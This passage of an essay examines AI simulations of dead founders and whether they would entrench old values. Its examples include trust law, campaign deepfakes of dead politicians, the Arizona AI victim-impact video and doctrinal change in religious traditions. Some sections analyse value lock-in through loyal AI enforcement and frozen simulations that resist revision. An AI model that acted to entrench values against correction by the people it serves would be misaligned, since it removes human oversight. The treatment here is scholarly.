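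Constitutions tend to last longer in richer and more democratic countries. Elkins and colleagues think stability helps because institutions and habits need time to grow around a set of rules, but they warn that their data can't show which causes which. In the book's conclusion, they also report signs that replacing a constitution from time to time has benefits.

Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer. In the 2007 estimates, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, against 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder. The risk of replacement was about 43% lower where a court could review laws against the constitution. The advantage of flexibility comes partly from the counting method, which treats a heavily amended constitution as the same constitution. Ginsburg and Melton (2014) later qualified the result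 on flexibility in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, finding that a country's habits of amendment predict change better than its formal amendment rule does.

A simulated founder that blocked amendments would make a constitution more rigid and, on this record, more likely to fall. One willing to adapt the text might help it last, as courts have. But this record comes from states that relied on human soldiers and officials. A regime with loyal AI enforcement might survive the rigidity that brought down others.

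### Trusts and the rule against perpetuities

Property law allows the dead some control over the living but limits it. They usually exercise this control through a trust, in which a trustee manages property for other people on terms the donor chose. In earlier English law, the fee tail kept land in one line of descendants, but owners escaped it through a "common recovery", a staged lawsuit that converted the land to outright ownership. Cronan (2023) argues in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* that this history can inform the law on trusts that last forever.

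The main limit on private trusts is the rule against perpetuities. Under the traditional version, which the law firm Faegre Drinker describes in *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law*, any interest in the property must vest within 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. An interest vests when it definitely belongs to a particular person, even if that person has to wait to enjoy it.

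Suppose a man dies in 2026 and leaves a fund to his daughter Anna for her lifetime, then to the first of her children to reach 21. Anna has no children yet. The gift is valid because any child of hers will reach 21 within 21 years of her death. If he had written 25, the gift to the child would be void from the start, because Anna could have a baby in 2040 and die in 2041, and the child would not turn 25 until 2065, 24 years after her death. The rule lets the man control the property during the lives of people he could have known and for roughly one childhood after that.

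American states have been relaxing the rule against perpetuities. Minnesota already had an alternative test, under which an interest was valid if it actually vested within 90 years. In 2025 it extended that period to 500 years, about 26 times Jefferson's 19-year limit. Faegre Drinker says the change put Minnesota among the majority of states that allow very long trusts. Cronan describes perpetual trusts as a fast-growing and underreported way to pass on wealth without tax. In *Eighteen Generations of Uncertainty*, Jacobs (2026) urges Arkansas to restore the rule to protect against a hereditary class.

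A simulated donor would make these long periods matter more. Written instructions go out of date, and human trustees then have to use their own judgment. A simulation could instead decide every year until 2525 which descendants deserved money and for what. The rule would still govern when the property had to vest, but it was not designed for a donor who can keep giving instructions. It also counts 21 years from a person's death. If a court ever treated the simulation as a living person, that period would never begin, so the law would need to specify human lives.

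Trust lawyers are already discussing the idea. In a 2025 article, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch of the law firm McGuireWoods considered appointing a donor-trained AI as trustee. They saw its appeal for people who want to keep control after death, but also problems with estate tax, asset protection and fiduciary duty. A trustee's fiduciary duty is to the beneficiaries, but a copy of the donor might put the donor's wishes first.

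Somebody also has to be able to hold the trustee to account. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that the law traditionally required trusts to have beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustee. The law now permits trusts for pets and frozen human remains, and most likely for maintaining an AI companion forever. If a donor left money to keep a simulation of himself running and put the simulation in charge, there might be nobody with a right to complain.

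### Charities and cy-près

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so the law needs a way to deal with purposes that go out of date. When the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, the cy-près doctrine (from an old French phrase for "as near as possible") lets a court redirect the money to a new purpose close to what the donor intended.

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. After the United States abolished slavery in 1865, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) that the money should go to educating freed slaves and helping poor Black people in and around Boston. Jackson had also left money to campaign for women's rights, including the vote, but that gift failed because the judges held that trying to change the law was not a charitable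 purpose. Jackson was ahead of the judges on women's rights, so control by the living does not always favour moral progress.

An accurate simulation of Jackson would have given the judges better evidence of what he wanted, such as whether he cared more about schools or about legal rights for freed people. But it could also have rejected every substitute for his original purpose. If it had power over the fund, it could have redirected the money at any time, even before the purpose failed, which a living donor who has made an outright gift normally cannot do. Courts could avoid giving the dead more control than the living by treating a simulated donor as a witness and keeping the decision for themselves.

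Hu and Long (2026) explore the opposite arrangement in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design project. A person writes a will, and after their death an AI agent with its own money carries it out on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. No relative or court could rewrite the will, and the agent would stop only under a procedure the person had accepted in advance. Visitors to the project's website can draft and rehearse such wills, but nobody can activate one.

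Hu and Long recognise that their design removes the "safety valve" provided by human trustees and judges, who can adapt a dead person's instructions or refuse to follow them. They give the example of Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. *The Trial* survives because Brod refused, whereas a faithful agent, they write, would have burned it.

### Stability against everything except chosen kinds of change

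In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues consider a compromise for whole institutions, which is to make them stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection". For example, AI guards might stop coups, bribery and gradual drift but allow change through a fair election. They note that this could require some of the same methods as locking in particular values, so designers would have to take care not to block progress by accident.

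Someone still has to decide whether a change came from an endorsed source. Suppose the voters of an all-male democracy decide to let women vote, and a popular president later asks voters to abolish elections. A guard that protects democratic change should accept women's suffrage but stop the president, even if most voters support him, because his proposal would prevent any later vote from reversing it. A simulated founder who believed that only men should vote would be tempted to find fault with the election that enfranchised women.

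A founder would have even more discretion in judging moral reflection than in judging a vote, which officials can count. Counting can't settle whether a change of mind came from a good argument, so a founder who had the final say could call every unwelcome conclusion manipulation.

A simulated founder is therefore poorly suited to guarding fair procedure. It mainly offers an opinion on every new question, and a guard should set such opinions aside. An AI trained only to check procedures would have less reason to cheat. The simulation could still explain why a rule exists, or be allowed to demand a second vote after a delay, as long as it had to accept the result.

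Jefferson's time limit would work better for such an office than for a whole constitution. Voters could decide every 19 years whether to reappoint the simulated founder. If they declined, the office would lapse and the government would carry on, so Madison's fear of a gap in lawful authority would not apply. But a majority could then dismiss a founder who was protecting a minority from it. A society that wants some protections to withstand majorities has to prevent ordinary votes from changing them, and it can limit the power of the dead by keeping those protections few.

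### Adapting liberal institutions instead

Goldstein and Salib defend "long-term liberalism", meaning market economies under democratic government, with separated powers and individual rights adapted to include AI systems. They doubt that the far future needs radically new institutions. One of their main arguments is that democracies can correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can notice that things are going badly and remove the government peacefully. Losing parties accept defeat because they may win the next election. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to correct mistakes to matter more as the future becomes harder to predict and bad policies become easier to entrench.

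They also question the route to lock-in, which depends on a dominant institution. By the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create one, and elections, separated powers and individual rights all help to prevent it. This is a good reason to protect those safeguards, but weaker evidence that they will hold, since AGI might remove obstacles that stopped earlier rulers. It is also little reassurance if AGI first arrives in a dictatorship.

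Goldstein and Salib point out that contracts, elections and legislation already let people commit themselves for different lengths of time. They don't see why anyone would prefer the much stronger commitment of an AI-enforced bargain. The dispute over territory suggests one reason. The southern country needs a promise that will hold even after the country is too weak to insist on it, and no court can reliably force a powerful state to comply. Their argument is more convincing for groups inside a liberal state than for rival states.

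They also argue that liberalism could produce good outcomes even if values were locked in, because markets can satisfy people's preferences without making anyone more moral. They concede that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consisted of objective goods such as friendship or art. The argument also depends on whose preferences count. Enslaved people could neither vote nor keep their earnings, so a society that had locked in slavery could have had efficient markets and regular elections that did not benefit them.

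Goldstein and Salib consider a similar proposal, in which a superintelligent AI does society's moral reflection and reports its conclusions. In their liberal version, the AI could propose policies and defend them in public but would have no special power to impose them. They suspect that such an AI might persuade few people. They do not discuss simulated founders, but a simulated founder under the same rule would be an adviser, and one whom people already revered could persuade them more easily.

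Even Goldstein and Salib would stop ordinary majorities from changing some rules. AI systems are easy to copy, so anyone with enough computing power could create voters who share their opinions. They suggest constitutional limits on AI reproduction or on the total share of votes AIs can hold, and possibly denying the vote to systems that follow a particular human's orders. Without such limits, a founder's followers could run enough copies of him to outvote everyone else.

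## The case that the living would control what the dead say

The third position starts from the fact that anyone who ran thousands of copies of a founder would also choose the records, instructions and language model that the copies' answers depend on. On this view, the founder's authority passes to the copies' owners, and a simulated founder mainly strengthens whoever holds office now. That leader could have the founder call for change as easily as defend tradition.

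### Dead politicians in election campaigns

M. Karunanidhi, who served several terms as chief minister of the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, died in 2018. In January 2024 a video likeness of him appeared at the launch of a colleague's memoir and praised the leadership of M. K. Stalin, his son and the chief minister at the time. Al Jazeera reported that party workers supplied the script.

A month later, on Jayalalithaa's birthday, her party released a message in an AI copy of her voice. It called Stalin's government corrupt and asked people to support Edappadi K. Palaniswami, the party's leader. Palaniswami had won a long struggle for control of the party against O. Panneerselvam, whom Jayalalithaa had twice chosen to stand in for her as chief minister. Nobody can know which of them she would have backed in 2024, but Palaniswami's side had the party's official channels and could use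 them to publish an endorsement in her voice.

Stalin's alliance won all 39 of the state's seats in that year's national election, and Palaniswami's party won none. The result is weak evidence about whether either recording affected the vote, because the same alliance had won 38 of the 39 seats in 2019, before the recordings existed.

Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for three decades through the political organization Golkar, died in 2008. In January 2024 Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar, posted a video in which an AI likeness of Suharto urged people to vote for the party's candidates. CNN reported that it drew 4.7 million views on X. Golkar then increased its seats in the national parliament from 85 to 102. The party also backed the winning presidential candidate, Prabowo Subianto, who was once Suharto's son-in-law, and nobody has separated the video's effect from that of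 the alliance.

Bal Thackeray founded Shiv Sena, a party based in Mumbai, in 1966 and led it until his death in 2012. The party split in 2022, and both halves claimed to be his true heirs. In April 2025, the half led by his son Uddhav played a speech in an AI version of Bal Thackeray's voice at a rally in Nashik. The speech attacked the rival half and its ally, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP).

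Opponents can use the dead too. In September 2025, the Congress party's Bihar branch posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother appeared to him in a dream and scolded him for exploiting her in politics. Within days, the Patna High Court ordered the video removed.

In each of these cases, the words served the people who published them. That is strong evidence of control over scripted likenesses, but not over chatbots that answer the public's questions, which can embarrass their owners. The cases also show very little about power, because no one has measured whether any of these appearances changed a vote.

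### How executives use dead founders

Company leaders have long cited dead founders, often to justify doing something new. *Invoking Alphonse* (Basque and Langley, 2018) studied how people at Desjardins, a financial cooperative in Quebec, invoked its founder, Alphonse Desjardins, over several decades, and found that his name could support new directions as well as continuity. *Toward a Theory of Using History Authentically* (Hatch and Schultz, 2017) followed the Danish brewer Carlsberg as it revived "Semper Ardens" ("always burning"), a motto of the founder's son Carl Jacobsen. Employees first used it for a line of speciality beers. Executives later used it to help unite a company that had grown through foreign takeovers.

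Kunio Nakamura, who became president of Matsushita's company in 2000, broke up the system of self-contained product divisions that Matsushita had introduced in 1933. Nakamura called his programme "destruction and creation", and said that only the founder's management philosophy was beyond question. He could therefore present ending one of the founder's best-known practices as loyalty to the founder.

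These studies support the claim that a company can revere its founder and still change. But researchers can more easily find leaders who invoked a founder to make a change than leaders who dropped a plan because the founder seemed to forbid it, so they may underestimate how much founders hold companies back.

Archives also limit what executives can claim. Nakamura had to work with what Matsushita had really said, and a critic could look up the same speeches and quote them against him. A simulation produces new statements that appear in no archive. A critic could show that Matsushita never said them but could not easily show that he wouldn't have, so the owner of a simulation has more freedom than Nakamura had.

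### The Arizona sentencing

The best-documented case of a simulated dead person influencing an official decision involves a private citizen, Christopher Pelkey. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey, who was 37 and unarmed, during a road rage incident in Chandler, Arizona. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

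At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, nine of Pelkey's relatives and friends described their loss to Judge Todd Lang. His sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey addressed the court. The likeness said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI from his picture and voice profile, and called the video "a true representation" of who he was. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men "probably could have been friends". The video also included real footage of Pelkey. The family's lawyer told CBS News that Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format.

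Wales wrote the AI figure's words. In an interview quoted in Gazette.ie's *AI delivers victim-impact statement in US*, she said that she had tried to keep her own feelings out of the script, and that her brother "said things that would never come out of my mouth". So a person can control a simulation without making it repeat their own opinions. Wales may have represented her brother honestly and well, but nobody else could check her judgment of what he would have said. She also told Gault, for *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), that she meant the video to sway the judge.

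Lang told the court, "I loved that AI". He called the forgiveness genuine and said he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed 10.5 years, which was the longest term he could give because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

It is hard to say whether the video made the judge more lenient or more severe. A message of forgiveness would normally favour a shorter sentence, but a vivid picture of the dead man could make his loss seem greater. Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, was surprised by the video and did not object. He later told Law360 that he believed it had lengthened the sentence (*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*). OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reported that Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, had expected the video to have a limited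 effect because a judge was watching instead of a jury.

On appeal, a new defence lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video did not disclose who had written the words, and that no evidence showed they matched Pelkey's views. She added that a relative reading the same words aloud would not have made them seem as authentic, according to the Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News. The state and the family replied that the video clearly credited his sister (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The state also pointed out that the message was consistent with something Pelkey himself had written, which his brother read in court.

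On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes their opinion, in which they compared the video with photographs in an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to being unfair, but they recorded a real event. The AI video "does not reflect actual events", the judges wrote, and its picture of Pelkey's thoughts was "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

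The judges' main reason was that the video was unreliable, though the defence had complained of its "undue emotional weight". They said it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he did say. The figure had said that it was made with AI, but it had also called itself a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges held that "No disclaimer could cure that error." They did not object to the real footage. They could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it played a part, and concluded that the hearing was fundamentally unfair. Because Lamm had not objected at the time, the defence had to meet the demanding standard of showing a fundamental error.

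Judge Lang is due to sentence Horcasitas again, and Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read her brother's lines herself. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes the flaw in the video as one of attribution. If Wales read the script aloud, she would remove that flaw, because the judge would hear the same words as her own belief about her brother.

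The case supports the third position in one important respect, because a living person wrote the words and an experienced judge who knew the figure was artificial still treated its forgiveness as the dead man's own. It also shows that an outside institution can take away the power to speak for the dead. However, the ruling concerns criminal sentencing in one state and doesn't limit what a company or party can attribute to its founder.

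### Points of control over a chatbot

A scriptwriter controls a likeness completely. The owner of a chatbot has less direct control, but can influence its answers at several stages.

The simulation's owner starts by choosing the sources. Jefferson, for example, condemned slavery in some of his writings, argued in others that Black people were inferior, and enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. A simulation built from his best-known political statements would sound like an early abolitionist unless the owner also included his plantation records. Every document could be genuine in either case. Heirs and companies often own a founder's private papers, so outsiders may not know what the builders left out.

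The owner also writes the model's instructions, including which themes to stress and which subjects to avoid. Panasonic's developers used such instructions to change their model's account of what matters most in management. Instructions are easy to change and usually secret, so a new chief executive could alter the founder's apparent priorities in an afternoon.

Replacing the language model can change a simulated founder's answers even if the sources and instructions stay the same. The effect is likely to be largest on subjects that the founder's words don't cover. An institution that rents its model from an AI company may have no control over these changes, because the company decides when to retire the model and which opinions the model won't express. Some of the power over a simulated founder could therefore belong to a supplier that has no interest in the founder.

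Finally, someone decides who may question the simulation and which answers to publish. Suppose a founder simulation supports a merger in 30% of its answers and opposes it in the rest, depending on the wording of the question. If an executive asks ten times, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one favourable answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The executive can publish that answer and delete the others. The published answer is genuine, and nobody has tampered with the simulation, but it misrepresents what the simulation usually says. Employees would soon discover the discrepancy if they could ask the question themselves.

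### Rival simulations of one founder

Several groups may have enough material to simulate the same founder. Their simulations would probably agree on subjects the founder discussed often, because they would draw on the same famous passages. They would be more likely to disagree on new subjects, where an institution most needs a ruling.

When two simulations of a founder disagree, followers have to ask who built each one and how, which is easy to ignore when there is a single official simulation. Competing simulations could therefore reduce the founder's authority by making the builders' choices visible. Hearing two confident but incompatible answers in the same voice might also teach people that neither answer is the founder's own.

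But people may trust the version built by their own side. Both halves of Shiv Sena kept claiming Thackeray after the party split, and neither side's claim led the other to stop revering him. Rival simulations could give each faction its own version of the founder and make the two harder to reunite.

A court or church council might also declare one of the rival simulations official. India's Election Commission made a similar choice when it awarded Shiv Sena's name and symbol to the half of the party opposed to Thackeray's son, mainly because that half had more of the party's elected members. Intellectual property law can have a similar effect. California gives heirs rights over the commercial use of a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years. Companies can also act on an estate's wishes. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped users of Sora, its video generator, from depicting Martin Luther King Jr.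 after his estate objected to disrespectful videos. Such controls protect the dead from abuse, but they also make it easier for one owner to monopolize a founder's voice.

### How control could turn into lock-in

Defenders of the first position can accept all of this and reply that the living need not stay in control. A leader who can rewrite a simulated founder knows the next leader can do the same. If he cares more about his programme than about keeping his own freedom to rewrite the founder, he has a reason to prevent further changes to the simulation while it agrees with him.

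The person who shaped the simulation could freeze the model and its instructions, give copies to many independent custodians, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. He could then write into the institution's charter that only this version speaks for the founder. The simulation would preserve values that were partly his own, but under the founder's older and more respected name. In that case the living would have shaped the simulation, as the third position holds, and it would then have locked those values in, as the first position holds.

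A fingerprint can show that a file is unchanged, but it can't make anyone obey the file. A successor who commanded the police could tear up the charter, as Vargas did in Brazil. To prevent that, the leader would need the kind of loyal AI enforcement that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Even then, whoever briefed the frozen simulation on current events would keep some control over its rulings, unless the leader had also fixed the briefing procedure.

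A faction could also use a simulated founder to entrench itself without locking in old values. Office-holders usually have the archive, the money and the official channels, so they are better placed than challengers to build a convincing simulation. Even a modest advantage compounds over several elections. A hypothetical party with a 70% chance of winning each election has about a 17% chance of winning five in a row. If the founder's endorsement raised its chance in each election to 80%, its chance of winning all five would be about 33%. This advantage would entrench the party more surely than its values, since a party can change its positions while it stays in power.

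Using a simulation may also limit the person who uses it. A chief executive who defeats opponents by insisting that everyone follow the simulated founder will find it awkward to ignore the simulation's next answer. He could have the developers change its instructions, but employees who had saved earlier answers might notice, which could damage both his reputation and the founder's. The more secretly a controller can change a simulation, the less it limits him. Public access and good records make manipulation harder, but they also make a simulation more suitable as a fixed authority.

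### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both views predict that a new simulation will mostly agree with the people who commissioned it, so agreement in the early years is little evidence for either. A simulated founder's opposition to something its owners badly wanted would be more informative, because observers could see whether the owners gave up the plan, changed the simulation or ignored its objection.

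A change of leadership would provide a clearer test. Suppose researchers asked a company's simulated founder the same 200 questions every six months and recorded the company's policies. Then a new chief executive arrives who favours large layoffs, which the simulation's answers have always opposed. If the answers become less opposed to layoffs within a year and the layoffs go ahead, the living are in control. If the answers stay the same and the company abandons the layoffs, the simulation may be holding policy in place. If the answers stay the same and the layoffs happen anyway, the simulation has little power. One episode could have other explanations, such as a recovery in sales that made layoffs unnecessary, so researchers would need to compare many institutions and several changes of leader.

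To judge whether a simulation has locked in old values, people would also need to know who can alter it or switch it off, and whether anyone has tried. If a simulated founder's answers stayed the same for 30 years, they might be locked in, or its owners might have been content with them, and only an attempt to change the answers would show which.

The campaign videos cannot provide this evidence, because a scripted likeness says only what its authors wrote. A company with a working chatbot could provide it by publishing each version's instructions and keeping old versions available for outsiders to question.

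## The case that traditions would keep revising themselves

Even if nobody can alter a simulated founder, its answers matter only if people accept them. The fourth position is that communities have long changed doctrines whose founders could not be corrected, and would do the same with a simulation. Jewish, Muslim, Christian and American constitutional history all include examples. But in most of them the founders were dead and so couldn't object. Some methods of revision depend on the founder's silence, while others would work even if the founder objected.

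### New rulings in the founder's name

The Babylonian Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and legend, includes a story in which Moses visits the future (Menachot 29b, translated in Posen Library's *The Talmud on the Oral Torah*). Moses finds God adding small crowns to the letters of the Torah and asks what they are for. God tells him that a man called Akiva ben Joseph will one day derive heaps of laws from them. Moses asks to see him, and finds himself at the end of the eighth row in Rabbi Akiva's study hall, unable to follow the lesson. He loses heart, but is reassured when the students ask where one ruling comes from and Akiva answers that it is a law given to Moses at Sinai.

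According to Posen Library's *Transmission and Reception of the Oral Torah*, the story presents the revelation at Sinai as already containing all later rabbinic interpretation, including parts that Moses did not know. This gives teachers a great deal of freedom, because they can credit the founder with a ruling he wouldn't recognise without claiming that he ever thought of it.

Akiva's answer satisfies the students partly because they can't question Moses. If they had asked him, he would have had to admit that he had never heard of the ruling. Akiva could have replied that a law may imply more than the lawgiver understood. The Moses of the story would probably have agreed, but a founder with firmer views about what he meant might not have.

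### Legal reasoning in Islam

Many twentieth-century historians thought that jurists had stopped revising Islamic law about a thousand years ago. The historian Joseph Schacht wrote that by about the year 900 scholars of every school of law considered the essential questions settled. From then on, in his account, jurists could only explain and apply what their predecessors had decided. Historians called this "closing the gate of *ijtihad*", the Muslim jurists' term for independent reasoning from the sources of the law. A jurist qualified to practise *ijtihad* is called a *mujtahid*, and following the established doctrine of a school is called *taqlid*.

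Hallaq (1984) argued in *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?* that the gate of ijtihad, or independent legal reasoning, never closed in theory or in practice. He found no mention of its closing in legal writing before about 1100. The qualifications for ijtihad were also easier to meet than historians had assumed. Al-Ghazali, a leading jurist who died in 1111, required jurists to know the 500 Quranic verses needed in law, but not to memorise them. A jurist who knew less could still reason independently about a single subject, such as divorce. Some later jurists said Muslims seemed to agree that no mujtahids, or jurists qualified for ijtihad, were left. Others denied this, so the consensus needed to make the closure binding never formed.

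Hallaq also explains how jurists won acceptance for new doctrines. By the late tenth century, most of them credited their ideas to the founder of their school, which protected them from the charge of dividing the community. Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who died in 855, answered his pupils' questions but left no legal system, so later scholars built one and attributed it to him. He accepted human reasoning in law only as a last resort, yet by about 1100 the Hanbali scholar Ibn Aqil used analogy as readily as jurists of other schools did. Hallaq thinks the Hanbalis had to become more moderate to survive within Sunni Islam, which eventually excluded groups that kept rejecting analogy. If the Hanbalis had been able to consult a faithful simulation of Ibn Hanbal, it would probably have opposed the change that Hallaq thinks their school needed to survive.

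Jurists could also choose among early authorities. In the sixteenth century, Ottoman jurists disagreed over charitable endowments made in cash. Earlier scholars of the Hanafi school had prohibited these endowments because they associated them with interest, but the practice was already common, and Abu al-Saud and his allies wanted to make it lawful. They revived the neglected opinion of Zufar, a student of the school's founder Abu Hanifa, and supported it with an argument from analogy. Their opponents cited Abu Hanifa. Simulations of Zufar and Abu Hanifa would presumably have kept disagreeing, but Abu al-Saud could not have relied on Zufar if the simulated Zufar had said that his opinion did not cover Ottoman endowments.

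Hallaq's critics mostly accept that new rulings continued. Sarıtaş (2025), in *Rethinking the Concepts of Ijtihād and Taqlīd in the Ḥanafī Tradition*, objects that Hallaq can't explain why jurists after the sixteenth century widely believed that no mujtahids remained, since original opinions kept appearing after that date. He concludes that the Hanafis changed their vocabulary more than their methods. Earlier Hanafis called a jurist a mujtahid if he could weigh competing opinions and choose between them on the evidence. Later ones reserved the highest rank for the founders of the schools and called the same work taqlid. They also allowed a jurist who knew a dead master's methods to apply them to a new problem and attribute the result to him. A simulated founder would do much the same, but a jurist has colleagues who can openly dispute his reasoning.

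Other scholars question whether taqlid was inferior to ijtihad. Daniel (2017), in *Scholarship in Plain English*, summarises Sherman Jackson's argument that jurists used taqlid to support new opinions with old authority. The jurist al-Qarafi, for example, relied on established doctrine to introduce a new way of deciding how far a legal rule extends. Mohammad Fadel, a law professor at the University of Toronto, has stressed predictability. *Islamic Legal Genres* (2021), from Harvard's Program in Islamic Law, reports a lecture in which he argued that the rule of law needs settled school doctrine because others cannot evaluate an opinion that a jurist reaches through solitary effort. A review of his book *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity* describes taqlid as a way to both preserve the law and adapt it in a controlled way.

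This kind of revision was still difficult. Recognised mujtahids became rare after the sixteenth century, and al-Shawkani, who died in 1839, complained that anyone who claimed the right to ijtihad was publicly defamed. Jurists who wanted to change the law usually had to present the change as loyalty to a dead master, and an AI simulation of that master could contradict them.

### Development of Catholic doctrine

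The Catholic Church holds that public revelation ended with the apostles, so its theologians have had to explain how later teaching can be new without adding to it. John Henry Newman, an English clergyman who became a Catholic in 1845, gave the best-known answer that year in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*. He thought that the content of a great idea becomes clear only as people apply it to new questions, and he proposed seven signs that a change is a true development:

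- It preserves the general character of the original.
- It keeps the same principles.
- It can absorb outside ideas without losing its identity.
- It follows logically from earlier teaching.
- Early hints of it exist.
- It protects earlier teaching instead of reversing it.
- It stays vigorous over a long period.

Newman also argued that if doctrine develops, Christians should expect an infallible authority that can tell true developments from corruptions.

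In a 1993 article, "Development in Moral Doctrine", the American federal judge and legal historian John T. Noonan Jr. compared theories of development with how the Church's moral teaching had changed. He pointed out that the Church had come to permit interest on loans, which it once forbade, and to forbid slavery, which it once permitted, and the persecution of heretics, which it once required.

Interest on loans fits Newman's signs best. Medieval theologians taught that a lender who sought any profit from a loan committed a mortal sin. They gradually recognised separate grounds for compensation, such as a loss the lender suffered or a profit he gave up by lending, and these eventually covered most commercial lending. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential of these theologians, had accepted compensation for a loss but rejected it for profit the lender only hoped to make. Later theologians overruled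 him on lost profit but still revered him. Overruling him would have been more awkward for them if a simulated Aquinas had kept repeating his objection.

The other two changes look more like reversals. In 1866 the Vatican's Holy Office stated that slavery in itself was not contrary to natural or divine law. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide meeting of bishops, listed it among infamies. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to profess whatever religion he judges true by the light of reason. The council's declaration on religious freedom, which passed by 2,308 votes to 70, affirmed a right to freedom from coercion in religion. Noonan accepted such changes as genuine developments arising from a deeper understanding of Christian love. In a 2005 review of Noonan's later book *A Church That Can and Cannot Change*, Cardinal Avery Dulles replied that the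 Church had mostly applied constant principles to new conditions and had reversed itself far less than Noonan claimed.

That disagreement is partly about what dead popes meant. Defenders of continuity say that Pius IX was condemning a particular nineteenth-century liberalism, but a simulated Pius IX might reply that he had meant exactly what he wrote. The council's vote would still stand, because a living pope and his bishops can overrule a dead pope on such a question. But fewer Catholics might believe that nothing essential had changed. Such a reply would also have strongly supported Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who rejected the declaration and cited earlier popes against it.

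### Madison's notes and the argument over slavery

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. James Madison took notes throughout the convention, but they did not appear until 1840, four years after his death. Americans, then in the middle of a national dispute over slavery, gained detailed new testimony about their founders' intentions.

The original Constitution never uses the word "slave". One clause counted three-fifths of "all other Persons" when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Another prevented Congress from banning the import of "such Persons" before 1808. A third required the return of any escaped "Person held to Service or Labour". Before Madison's notes were published in 1840, a hopeful reader could suppose that the framers had avoided the word because they expected slavery to die out. The notes showed that delegates from the Deep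 South had demanded protection for slavery as a condition of joining the Union, and that other delegates had agreed to a bargain.

Wendell Phillips, a Boston abolitionist trained as a lawyer, published extracts in 1844 under the title *The Constitution a Pro-Slavery Compact*. He argued that the framers had knowingly made a deal with slaveholders, so nobody who opposed slavery could in good conscience swear to support the Constitution. He wanted the free states to leave the Union. The extracts strengthened an existing argument, since his ally William Lloyd Garrison was already calling for disunion in 1842 on moral and religious grounds.

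Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838, at first shared their view but publicly abandoned it in 1851. In a speech in Glasgow on 26 March 1860, he argued that the American people were bound only by what the framers had written in the Constitution, "not what they were ashamed or afraid to say". The people had adopted that text, he reasoned, but they could not have agreed to anything said in the framers' debates, which were held in secret and stayed unpublished for decades.

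Douglass then turned to the disputed clauses. He argued that the three-fifths clause penalised slaveholding states, because they would gain seats by freeing their slaves. He said the clause on imports let Congress end the slave trade after 1808. The clause on fugitives, he argued, could apply to apprentices and others who owed labour under a contract, but not to slaves, who could not make a contract and so owed nobody any labour.

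If Douglass and Phillips could have questioned a faithful simulation of Madison in 1860, it would have sided with Phillips on the history. Madison had told Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788 that the clause on fugitives was "expressly inserted, to enable owners of slaves to reclaim them". Douglass could have pointed out that Madison's own notes record him saying it would be wrong to admit into the Constitution the idea of property in men. The simulation could have answered that the delegates protected slavery without using the word.

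Douglass would have done better to ask whether the framers' intentions mattered. In 1821 Madison wrote to the newspaper editor Thomas Ritchie that the convention's debates "can have no authoritative character" as a guide to the Constitution's meaning. He thought the meaning should come from the text and from the state conventions that ratified it. An accurate simulation might therefore have agreed with Phillips about what the framers wanted and with Douglass in doubting whether it bound anyone. Madison's remarks at Virginia's ratifying convention would still have been a problem for Douglass, because Madison thought those conventions were a proper guide.

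Douglass's argument could still hold if a founder disputed it, because it already set aside the framers' private intentions. But his listeners had to set them aside too, and they might have found that harder with Madison there to contradict him. Readers who claimed only that the framers had secretly hoped for abolition would have had no reply if Madison denied it.

Neither reading ended slavery. In Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, and said it was following the Constitution's meaning when it was adopted. A court that reasoned this way would probably have treated a simulated Madison as the best evidence of that meaning.

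### Majority rule over revelation

Another Talmudic story goes further than Douglass, because the lawgiver is present, takes a side, and loses. The dispute, in Bava Metzia 59b (translated in Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*), concerns an oven cut into segments with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer says it is not a complete vessel and so cannot become ritually impure. The other rabbis say it can, because it works as an oven.

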